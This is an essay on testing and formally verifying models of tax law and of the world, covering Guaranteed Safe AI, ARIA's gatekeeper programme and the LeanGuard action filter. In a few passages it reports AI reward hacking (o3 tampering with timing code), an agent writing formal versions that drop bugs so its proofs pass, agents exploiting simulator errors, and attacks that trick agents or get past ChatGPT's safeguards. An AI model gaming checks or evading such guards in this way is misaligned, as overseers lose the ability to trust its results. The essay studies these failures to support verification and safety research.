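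These objections matter much less for modest targets. If one expert gives a model a 90% chance of having no faults and another gives it 1%, both can be at least 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% after 751 random cases without a failure. For a limit of one in a million, the same 751 passes raise the first expert's guaranteed confidence only from 90% to 90.007% and the second's from 1% to 1.0007%. The two would still disagree almost as much as before, and only evidence from outside the tests could resolve the disagreement.

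## What deliberately chosen cases can show

The rule of three requires randomly chosen cases, so testers who pick cases by judgment can't use it. But they can test where they expect mistakes. If they also know enough about how the model works, a few chosen cases can prove it correct.

### Finding faults or measuring the error rate

*Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two goals of testing. In debug testing, testers look for faults so that programmers can remove them. In operational testing, they draw cases from the operational profile to find out how reliable the program already is.

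Partition testing chooses cases systematically by dividing the possible inputs into kinds and taking at least one case from each. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared it with random testing in simulations and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. Hamlet and Taylor found in 1990 that partition testing has a clear advantage only when some kinds of input fail unusually often. These results contradicted the earlier assumption that a systematic choice of cases would find faults much better than random draws.

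Suppose 20 kinds of tax return are equally common, and a program makes mistakes on only one kind. If it is wrong on 10% of those returns, testing one case from each kind has a 10% chance of finding a failure, and testing 20 random cases has a 9.5% chance. Testing 22 random cases would be slightly more likely to find a failure than testing one from each kind. If the program is wrong on every return of that kind, testing one case from each kind is certain to find a failure, while testing 20 random cases has only a 64% chance.

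Finding failures isn't the final aim, though. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997) asked which kind of testing leaves the more reliable program once programmers have fixed everything the tests revealed, and they found special cases in which each is better. Let q_i be the share of returns in use that fault i affects, and d_i the probability that one test reveals it. If no two faults affect the same return and every repair works, then after n tests

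expected error rate = the sum of q_i × (1 − d_i)^n.

When test cases are drawn at random from the operational profile, the chance that a case reveals fault i (d_i) equals the chance that the fault affects a case in actual use (q_i). Suppose a tax program has one fault that affects 2% of returns and another that affects one in 100,000. A tester who concentrates on obscure exceptions might instead have a 0.5% chance per case of revealing the common fault and a 5% chance of revealing the rare one.

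| 100 cases | Chance of finding the common fault | Chance of finding the rare fault | Expected error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87% | 0.1% | 0.27% |
| Chosen | 39% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

The chosen cases find more faults on average than the random ones but leave an error rate more than four times as high. If programmers had already removed the common fault, the random cases would achieve almost nothing, while the chosen ones would probably remove the only fault left. The better method therefore depends on how good the program is to begin with. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) examines this question. After either kind of debug testing, the builders still need a fresh random sample to estimate the remaining error rate.

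### When a few cases amount to a proof

For people who paid $45,000 in state and local taxes in 2025, the correct deduction is $40,000 at incomes up to $500,000, falls in a straight line to $10,000 at $600,000, and stays there. Suppose a tester knows from reading the code that it also computes a straight line on each of these three intervals. Then the difference between the code's answer and the correct one is also a straight line on each interval, and a straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. Passing at two different incomes in an interval therefore proves that the code is right throughout that interval.

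Each threshold needs its own case, because a programmer may have treated an income of exactly $500,000 differently from the incomes on either side. Six cases inside the intervals and two at the thresholds determine the deduction for every income. If taxes paid can also vary, each region needs three cases that don't lie on one line. With k varying amounts, each region needs k + 1 suitably placed cases.

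This argument depends on knowing the structure, which passing the cases can't establish. The bad repair that omits the $10,000 floor but sets the cap at $10,000 for incomes above $650,000 passes all eight cases if the tester uses incomes of $700,000 and $900,000 for the top interval, but it is still wrong at $620,000. The code has a threshold at $650,000 that the law lacks, and the reliable way to find it is to read the code. Rounding also invalidates the argument. GPT-6's code for the tips deduction is right at incomes of $160,000 and $170,000 but wrong at nearly every income in between, because the deduction changes in steps there under both the law and the code.

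A similar argument works for polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying amounts. If the law and the code are both known to be polynomials of degree at most d in one variable, agreement on d + 1 different cases proves that they agree on every case. The number of cases needed grows quickly with more variables. A polynomial of degree 3 in ten variables has 286 coefficients, so a full proof takes 286 well-chosen cases.

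Random cases take far less work if the tester will accept a tiny risk of passing a wrong formula. DeMillo and Lipton published a result of this kind in 1978, and Zippel and Schwartz soon proved closely related ones. In the version now called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/N, where N is the number of equally likely values for each variable. For degree 3 and a million values, a wrong formula would pass a single random case at most three times in a million.

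The rule of three needs about 300 passes to bound the error rate below 1%, because it allows for an error region of any shape. A wrong polynomial gives the wrong answer almost everywhere, so one case nearly always reveals it. But tax rules contain many thresholds and roundings, so the lemma applies at most to the formula within one branch, and only if the program does the arithmetic exactly.

### Planting faults

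Usually nobody knows the structure well enough for a proof. Testers can still measure how sensitive their cases are by planting faults. In mutation analysis, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and the testers count how many of these altered copies, called mutants, fail at least one case. Here are four mutants of the three-line deduction rule, tried on three cases:

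| Planted fault | Income $550,000, taxes $45,000 | Income $80,000, taxes $8,000 | Income $700,000, taxes $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 floor removed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| "max" for "min" in the last line | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 0.03 for 0.30 | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| $44,000 for $40,000 | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The middle case, the most ordinary of the three, catches only one of the four faults, but together the cases catch all four. Some changes don't affect any answer. For example, the reduction could start at "$500,000 or more" instead of "more than $500,000" without changing any result, because the reduction at exactly $500,000 is zero. Testers have to recognise such mutants and leave them out of the count.

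A low mutation score shows that the cases are weak. A high score is harder to interpret, because real faults may not resemble the planted ones. For example, the limit on this deduction depends on a slightly modified measure of income. If a programmer used unmodified income by mistake, none of the three cases would reveal the error, because each gives only one income figure. Deleting a line can imitate a forgotten provision, but only if the program includes that provision. If the builders never noticed the paragraph about widowed home sellers, the program has no line for it to delete, so no mutant will test whether the cases catch that omission.

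The score also counts each planted fault once, however many people it would affect, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate. It doesn't measure how many real faults remain, either. One old method estimates the total number of real faults by assuming that they are as easy to find as planted ones. If the cases catch 18 of 20 planted faults and nine real ones, the method estimates that there were ten real faults in all. But if the model passes every case, the cases have found no real faults, so the method estimates that there were none, even if the cases caught only one of 20 planted faults.

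### Exploring every path through a program

A computer can choose the cases too. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, describe a tool for programs written in Catala, the programming language for law. It works in a loop:

1. It runs the program on some input and records which way each condition went.
2. It reverses the last condition that it hasn't yet reversed.
3. It asks a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, for an input that would take this new path.
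4. It repeats this until no new paths remain or time runs out.

Their example is a made-up tax law with a basic rate of 20%. One article sets the rate at 10% for incomes up to $10,000, and another sets it at 15% for households with at least three children. The tool produces four cases:

| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 10% rate |
| $0 | 3 | Conflict between two exceptions |
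| $10,000.01 | 2 | 20% rate |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | 15% rate |

Catala stops with an error when two exceptions apply and nothing ranks them. Here the code follows the text correctly, but the text doesn't specify what a poor household with three children should pay, so a lawyer has to decide.

The largest trial used the French rules on housing benefit for tenants, which take up 19,655 lines including the text of the law. The tool generated 186,390 cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes, and these exposed one conflict, which concerns people who share a rented bedroom with flatmates. Merigoux had already found it by hand while writing the program. The public administrations he asked thought the situation unlikely and offered no interpretation.

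Because these programs were mature, Goutagny and colleagues also planted faults in the housing program. They made 20 altered versions by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing a condition. The tool detected all 20, taking about half a second on average. But each of these faults makes the program stop with an error for somebody. If a programmer typed 51% instead of 15%, the program would run normally, and the tool would output a case with far too much tax without marking it as wrong.

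Someone therefore has to work out the right answers. At an hour per case, 186,390 cases would take one expert about 93 years. To make checking by hand easier, the tool uses round amounts where it can. In a smaller version of the housing rules, limited to mainland France and fewer than ten children, it used multiples of 100 in 87% of 17,435 cases. Round amounts are poor at revealing rounding faults, however, and the work did uncover one such fault, a small difference between Catala's interpreter and the Python programs that Catala produces.

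Covering every path also tests the combinations of provisions in the program that hand-written cases tend to miss. But one case per path isn't enough to confirm the formula on that path, since even a straight line takes two points to determine. The tool also only partly supports lists and some date calculations, so it may miss paths in a rule like the one for home sellers, which depends on whether two years have passed since a death. And because it explores the program rather than the statute, it finds no paths for a provision that the programmers left out.

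### Comparing related taxpayers

Metamorphic testing does not require knowing the correct answer to each case. The tester checks whether the program's answers to similar cases compare as they should. In tax software, for example, a blind taxpayer should never owe more than a sighted one who is otherwise identical. If the program breaks this rule, at least one of its two answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

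Simple comparisons can miss large errors. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, by Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a program that taxes all income at 12%. The law taxes the first $11,600 at 10% and the next part at 12%, so someone with $20,000 owes $2,168, but the program charges $2,400. The program still satisfies the rule that people with higher incomes never pay less tax.

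Their remedy, higher-order metamorphic testing, compares rates of change across three or more taxpayers. One test uses incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, with the tax rate rising from 12% to 22% at $40,525. Tax should rise by 12 cents per dollar between the first two incomes, and by an average of about 18 cents per dollar between the first and the third. The program passes if the second of these rates is higher than the first. The test would therefore catch a program that charged a flat rate, but not one that charged 24% instead of 22% above the threshold.

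Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues built these tests into Synedrion, a system of AI agents that writes tax software. One agent turns tax publications into structured rules, others write and review the code, and a testing agent generates metamorphic tests and returns any violations for repair. The table shows results for the hardest of six tasks, the taxation of retirement payments. Each figure is the share of test cases passed, averaged over ten generated programs.

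| Language model | One coding agent | Team without metamorphic tests | Team with simple comparisons | Team with higher-order tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 62% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 85% | 90% | 95% |

Most of the improvement came from the rest of the team, and the higher-order tests added another 10 to 13 points. They also raised the lowest score among GPT-4o's ten programs from 72% to 88%. But using them on this task about quadrupled the amount of text the language models processed. All three models are now several generations old, so the benefit may be larger or smaller today.

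The scores come from a reference program that the researchers wrote by hand for tax year 2021 and admit may contain bugs. They generated the test cases by exploring that program's paths, so the percentages aren't error rates for real taxpayers.

A metamorphic test also depends on someone's reading of the law. The plausible rule that tax never falls as income rises is false for some low-paid parents, because their earned income tax credit grows with their wages. A language model that misinterprets the credit could generate a false comparison and then introduce an error into a correct program to satisfy it.

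### Translating there and back

Reversing a translation is another way to check it without an answer key. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model turn a rule into logic, turn the logic back into English, and turn that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model identifies the step that first changed the meaning, and the system redoes that step and the ones after it, up to three times.

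The experiment covered 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 rules on hunting, fishing and wildlife. The table shows how many rules ended with two equivalent versions. One wildlife rule is missing from the GPT-5.2 results because that model produced no usable first translation of it.

| Rules | Language model | Without repair | With repair | With repair, Claude finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
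| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | Same |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | Same |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always attributed errors to the first step, which made its repairs slow and less effective. The results improved a great deal when Claude took over only the task of locating the errors.

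The increase after repair doesn't mean that the formal rules improved by as much. On the traffic rules, Claude attributed the error to the first translation in only about a quarter of its diagnoses. In the rest, the system changed the English version or the second translation, which may remove false alarms but leaves the original formal rule unchanged.

To test whether rules that pass the solver's check are translated more accurately, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Across all the repair methods, it classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. This model is unreliable on legal text, so one of the researchers also judged 25 formal rules without seeing the solver's verdict. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were eight of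 the 11 that had failed, and the rest had small mistakes. Passing the check therefore seems to be weak evidence of a good translation, and failing it is often a false alarm.

Some mistakes pass every time. Suppose the first translation of the home-sale rule drops the condition that the couple must have qualified just before the death. The English version made from it won't include the condition, so the second translation will lack it too, and the solver will correctly report that the two translations are equivalent.

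Proofs about a translated program have the same weakness. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, gave an AI agent a proof checker, 103 correct Python programs and 103 with known bugs. When the agent could organise the work as it liked, it produced proofs of correctness for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The proofs were valid for the formal versions the agent had written, but those versions no longer contained the bugs. Lahiri then made the agent translate each program in separate stages, without knowing what it would have to prove. It reached a verdict on only 128 of the 206 programs, but 92% of those verdicts were right.

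### Nine readings of the same law

Several formal models of one text can show where its meaning is in doubt. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine language models to formalise ten provisions of EU law in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. The provisions cover questions such as when a contract term is unfair, when someone can have personal data erased and which uses of AI are illegal. Each formal model is a tree of yes-or-no conditions that leads to a yes-or-no conclusion.

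Han and colleagues had reference programs for the 50 cells they checked. Vernie and Grabmair had no reference, so they compared the models with one another. They illustrate the method with an invented rule under which an organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, which are that the retention period has expired and that the person has asked for erasure, but it doesn't say whether one is enough. Two formal models might read:

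```
A: may keep = legal basis and not (expired or requested)
B: may keep = legal basis and not (expired and requested)
```

Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible situations, and the two models disagree in two of them, where there is a legal basis and exactly one ground applies. Both models would pass a set of worked cases that included neither situation.

Real provisions have far too many combinations to list by hand, so the method has several steps:

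1. Claude Opus 4.6 matches conditions that express the same legal concept in different models.
2. For each pair of models, the program finds the most detailed concepts that both contain and treats these as the facts of a case.
3. A solver finds the smallest combinations of facts that force the two models to disagree, and continues until these cover every disagreement.
4. Claude turns selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

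Nine models of each provision make 36 pairs, or 360 across the ten provisions. Vernie and Grabmair excluded 56 pairs whose models had too few concepts in common, since such models usually appear equivalent only because there is little to compare. About half of the remaining 304 pairs were equivalent, and the rest disagreed on at least one combination of facts.

Models that looked alike weren't much more likely to agree. Even in the quarter of pairs with the most shared structure, only 42% were equivalent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's models disagreed with the others in 71% of their pairs and Qwen 3.5's in 32%, but Vernie and Grabmair warn against reading this as a ranking, because a model that disagrees with the others may be correct. Vernie and Grabmair also chose provisions with complicated conditions, so simpler laws might produce less disagreement.

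The most disagreements between any pair of models was 58,283 combinations of facts. Like the number of faults, this count is weak evidence of how many people are affected. If we knew how common each combination was, we could calculate a lower limit on the two models' combined error rate. Suppose two models disagree on 4% of real situations, each of which has one correct answer. At least one model is wrong in each of those situations, so their error rates add up to at least 4%.

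The clearest disagreement concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data, such as the shape of their faces. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the test story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces and isn't used to label or filter lawfully acquired data.

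Four of the formal models, by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, make the system illegal. Another four, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5, make it legal. The question doesn't arise in the ninth, by DeepSeek-V3.2, because of how it is structured. The models that make the system legal treat law enforcement as an exception in its own right, while those that make it illegal also require the data to have been lawfully acquired.

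Legal commentators disagree about this clause too. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. Vernie and Grabmair don't say which side is right. Passing a worked case about this clause would show only that the model's answer matched the reading of whoever wrote the answer key.

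Other disagreements come from plain mistakes. In another story, a gym manager improvises a contract clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries, and a new member has no chance to change it. EU law can treat such a clause as unfair only if the parties didn't negotiate it individually. Kimi's model counts the clause as not individually negotiated only if the gym drafted it in advance and also failed to prove that it was negotiated. Claude's and GLM's models accept either condition, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

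The method has weak points. Nobody knows how often Claude matched the wrong conditions, and Vernie and Grabmair didn't check systematically whether its stories fit the combinations they were based on. The language models were given only the article, without the related articles, guidance and judgments that a lawyer would consult. The comparison also misses differences in detail below the shared concepts. For example, if one formal model lists the valid ways to request erasure and the other has just "requested", the solver doesn't check the list.

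Comparing two models can't reveal an error they share, just as checking a model against an answer key can't reveal a mistake that the key repeats. Kimi's and GLM's models both treat advance drafting as part of the definition of a term that wasn't individually negotiated. The directive says only that a term drafted in advance always counts as not individually negotiated, so other terms can count too. Finding this error takes someone who knows the directive or the Commission's guidance on it.

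## When a planner or a prover relies on the model

An error rate is an average over the situations people apply a model to, but some uses depend on more than the average. A theorem prover may take the model's rules as premises and prove that an AI agent will never take a certain action. A planner may search thousands of possible actions for one the model permits.

Whether a theorem proved from a model is also true of the world depends on the parts of the model that the proof uses. For example, the faulty program uses only wages to calculate the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes, but a prover can still show from it that nobody deducts more than they paid. The proof uses only the last line, which takes the smaller of the taxes paid and the limit, so the theorem holds for real taxpayers no matter how wrong the limit is.

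The prover can also show from the same program that selling a home never lowers anybody's deduction. One exception is enough to refute this theorem, and the single person with wages of $450,000 is an exception, because a $400,000 profit on a home reduced that person's deduction. Few people have that combination of wages and profit, so the program might well pass a thousand random returns despite the error.

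*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that hackers have exploited gaps like this to break into some formally verified computer systems through physical properties of the hardware. A proof about software usually assumes that the hardware works as described.

### Contradictory rules

A formal model can also contain two rules that cannot both be true. Suppose one rule gives every unmarried home seller an exemption limit of $250,000, and another gives recently widowed sellers $500,000, but nobody has written that the second overrides the first. For a recently widowed seller, a prover can then argue:

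limit = 250,000 and limit = 500,000
so 250,000 = 500,000
so 0 = 250,000 (subtracting 250,000 from both sides)
so 0 = 1 (dividing by 250,000)
so 0 = x, for any amount x.

In ordinary logic, a contradiction makes every statement provable. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any statement Q, and if P is also false, Q must be true. From a model that contains a contradiction, a prover could therefore show that everybody's tax is zero and also that it is a million dollars. It could likewise show that an agent never exceeds its spending limit and that it always does.

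Worked cases may never expose the contradiction. A program usually tries its rules in some order and stops at the first that applies. If it checks for recent widowhood first, it returns the right limit for every seller and passes every case. The contradiction matters once someone gives the same rules to a prover as statements that are all true. The Prolog program that could derive three different taxes for Alice would cause the same problem if its rules were used as premises. Together with the statement that she owes a single amount, they would imply that $7,208 equals $5,820.

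The rarity of the affected situation doesn't matter. A proof about a waiter's tips can use the contradiction involving a widow's exemption, as long as the model allows for recently widowed sellers. If it doesn't, the two rules prove instead that no seller has recently been widowed. An automated prover searches for any valid proof, and the shortest one may use the contradiction.

Asking the prover to derive 0 = 1 is an easy way to test for a contradiction, but if the prover finds no proof, it may have missed one. An example that includes a recently widowed seller and satisfies every rule at once is more convincing evidence that the rules are consistent. Builders can also write the rules as functions. A function in Lean returns exactly one value for each input, so the two limits can't both apply. The programmer then has to decide which rule takes precedence, and a bad decision produces an ordinary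 wrong answer that a worked case could catch.

### Errors that a planner seeks out

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the actions open to a planner is one that the model permits but shouldn't. If the planner draws 10,000 candidates independently, the chance that at least one of them is wrongly permitted is

1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%.

On average, the model will wrongly permit ten candidates, but the planner has to choose one of them for the error to affect its plan. A longer search makes that more likely only if the planner tends to prefer wrongly permitted actions. If its preferences are unrelated to the model's errors, its favourite is no more likely to be wrong than any other permitted candidate.

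A planner will often seek out a model's mistakes, because people mostly write rules against things that somebody would otherwise want to do. Imagine a tax-planning agent that uses the wages-only program to find the arrangement with the lowest tax. A client with $600,000 in wages gets a $10,000 deduction, but because of the program's fault, one with $450,000 in wages and $150,000 in profit on shares appears to get $40,000. Some taxpayers have that mix by chance, but the agent would recommend it to every client who could arrange it. It would have no reason to seek out GPT-6's mistake with tips, which makes people pay too much.

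Let ε be the share of candidates that the model wrongly permits, and a the share of those that look better than every rightly permitted action. A planner that takes the best-looking of n permitted candidates then chooses a wrong one with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε × a)^n.

For ε of one in 1,000:

| Candidates searched | All wrong ones look best | One in ten does | One in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
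| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

Real candidates are rarely independent. A planner that tries small variations on one plan may never reach an error, while one that keeps moving towards higher scores may reach one much sooner than random draws would.

In effect, the planner determines its own operational profile. If it always ends up in a region that makes up one in 1,000 of the test cases, the factor r that converts an error rate in testing into one in use is 1,000, so a 0.1% bound on the error rate in testing becomes a 100% bound in use. Error rates can rise steeply even when nobody is searching for mistakes. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites a neural network that solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles like those it was trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in.

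Testers can respond by sampling the planner's choices instead of ordinary situations. If 300 randomly chosen plans are all permissible under the real rules, the rule of three bounds the share of bad plans at 1%. That bound applies only to the planner as tested, since even giving it more time to search changes which plans it chooses.

Learning agents have long exploited errors in simulators. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, so it scored very well in the imitation and badly in the real game. Language models similarly exploit scoring programs, which are formal models of success. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the code that timed a program it was supposed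 to speed up.

People also search for failures that testing missed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers had evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They draw the general lesson from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A formal stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgement in normal situations but differ from it under optimisation, so a stronger planner needs a more accurate specification.

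### What guaranteed safety asks of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about AI systems because they think tests alone can't give enough assurance for the most dangerous ones. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or has at most a stated probability of violating it.

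The world model has to cover every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate them, which means allowing for more outcomes than can really happen. They rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. At level 0 there is no world model, and at level 5 none is needed, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The levels in between are:

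- **Level 1:** a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read.
- **Level 2:** a learned system that generates causal models. People test it by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
- **Level 3:** causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that experts in the field have fully audited.
- **Level 4:** models that come with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.

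The level 2 check is the closest to running worked cases, but it uses published theories instead of situations, and it shows little about anything those theories leave out. The later levels rely on reading and proof. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having language models write the world model as a program, and they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

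A simple example shows how a proof about a model could carry over to the world. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. Then the system should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 99% over ten steps, 90% over 100 and 37% over 1,000.

ε is hard to find because it must bound the errors along the path the system actually takes, and randomly drawn test cases bound them only for random situations. A planner that tends to choose paths where the model is wrong could encounter an error at the first step.

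### Criticisms, replies and the state of the programme

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data about starting conditions would be very hard to get.

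Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that the guarantee will then be weaker where the model is less reliable. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

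The last reply is the strongest, though making it means accepting much of what Hatfield-Dodds says. The argument from dangerous AI is not enough to support its conclusion, because a dangerous AI would only have to predict the results of its own plan, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might try.

Dickson also described supporters as expecting proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martínez-Suñé answered that the position paper doesn't depend on such proofs, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This is fair, but a proof that the limit is met still holds only relative to the world model.

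The hardest case is human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should specify a set of things each person might do, without predicting which, and that the proof should cover all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's contributors, asked how anyone could do this soundly for human psychology when the proposal is meant for AI systems that might be able to manipulate people. A set wide enough to include whatever a manipulated person might do may leave very little to prove, but a narrower set may leave out some of that behaviour.

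Young claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. No known method solves every large NP-complete problem quickly, but solvers handle many of them in practice, so this result alone doesn't rule out useful proofs.

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a UK research funding agency. ARIA's (2025) call for proposals described the aim as building "gatekeeper" AI from world models and proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA explained in November 2025 that it had dropped the programme's machine-learning phase because its director had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

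In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

This approach suits software better than most of the world, because a program's code is already a formal object. Ammann cites an earlier US programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, she suggests that the goal may have to change from correctness to consistency, which would rule out contradictions but not false premises. She also expects that as AI takes over proving, trust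 will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

### LeanGuard

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs between an AI agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tries to act, for example by refunding an order, the program checks the action against a policy written in Lean and lets it through only if the policy allows it.

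Under the policy, an action needs at least one permit, must meet every requirement that applies, and must not match any forbid rule. A conflict between a permit and a forbid rule therefore leads to a refusal rather than a contradiction. LeanGuard also refuses if a fact is missing or malformed. Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard never allows an action that the policy's formal meaning excludes. A script rejects any theorem that relies on a non-standard axiom or on the placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

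LeanGuard's guarantee holds if the facts supplied to it are accurate and every action that matters passes through it. The guarantee is relative to the policy that people reviewed. For one benchmark of customer-service tasks, the policies had 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted them from the written instructions, and people corrected them by hand. The proofs can't catch mistakes that remain after this drafting and correction.

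On this benchmark, agents built on five language models took at least 33 forbidden actions without LeanGuard and none with it. The count with LeanGuard was zero by design, because Sankar and colleagues counted violations of the same Lean policy that LeanGuard enforces. They also had a language model judge the agents against the original written instructions. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% when LeanGuard was on and explained its refusals.

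An audit of the 88 conversations behind the 6.5% found that the judge was sometimes wrong. In other cases, the written instructions contained a requirement that the Lean policy lacked, such as a limit on total data top-ups. In a few, the record of the customer's consent was wrong; one approval, for example, left out the customer's limit on the payment. The theorem held in all of these conversations.

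The second benchmark tested attacks that try to trick agents into harmful actions. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It had not allowed any action that changed anything in the 289 attacks, across all types, that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false diagnosis or a request for card details, and the policy doesn't cover text. Nobody had designed these attacks to get around LeanGuard, so an attacker who knew about it would presumably try to cause harm through text more often.

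### Making the errors harder to reach

A planner that searches fewer actions has fewer chances to find an error in the model. LeanGuard's experimental repair tool is a small planner that looks for a permitted alternative to a refused action. It tries at most 32 changes, all of which must preserve what the user wanted. If one in 1,000 changes were wrongly permitted, a set of 32 would have about a 3% chance of including one, while a set of 10,000 would have a nearly 100% chance. The tool found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of 252 refusals that a change of details could fix. So far it has run only on recorded conversations.

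If the list of actions is short enough, people can review every entry instead of sampling. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. But the list also has to stay short when actions are combined, and twenty actions make 3.2 million different sequences of five.

A cautious model wrongly refuses some actions so that it wrongly permits fewer. A planner can't exploit a wrong refusal, because it never takes the action. Builders could, for instance, allow an action only if several separately written models all permit it, which would leave only the wrong permissions that all the models share. Over-approximation also makes a model cautious. A proof that covers every behaviour in a wide set also covers the real behaviour, provided the set includes it.

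The system also refuses harmless actions. In the attack benchmark, LeanGuard had permission to read records but not to change them, and the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half of the tasks lost were medical ones in which LeanGuard had refused to register the patient. In telecoms, legitimate tasks rarely required changes, so the permitted actions covered most of what users needed. Success there stayed at about 75%, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

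Monitoring after deployment limits how long an error can do damage. The monitor compares events with the model's predictions, and if they disagree, it stops the system or hands over to a simpler backup. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car needs such a backup, since switching off its controller on the road would be dangerous. They also propose approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. If the error probability is one in 1,000 per step, a proof that covers ten steps is less likely to fail than one that covers 1,000, but the total risk falls only if the checks between periods catch mistakes in the model.

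Monitoring is useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right and monitoring can reveal that it isn't. One critic, in a comment on the defence of the proposal, called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring helps only when the error shows up before the damage is done. For example, the planning agent's owners could stop it recommending the arrangement based on the wages-only fault if the IRS rejected the first few returns, but if audits took two years, the agent would already have recommended it for two filing seasons.
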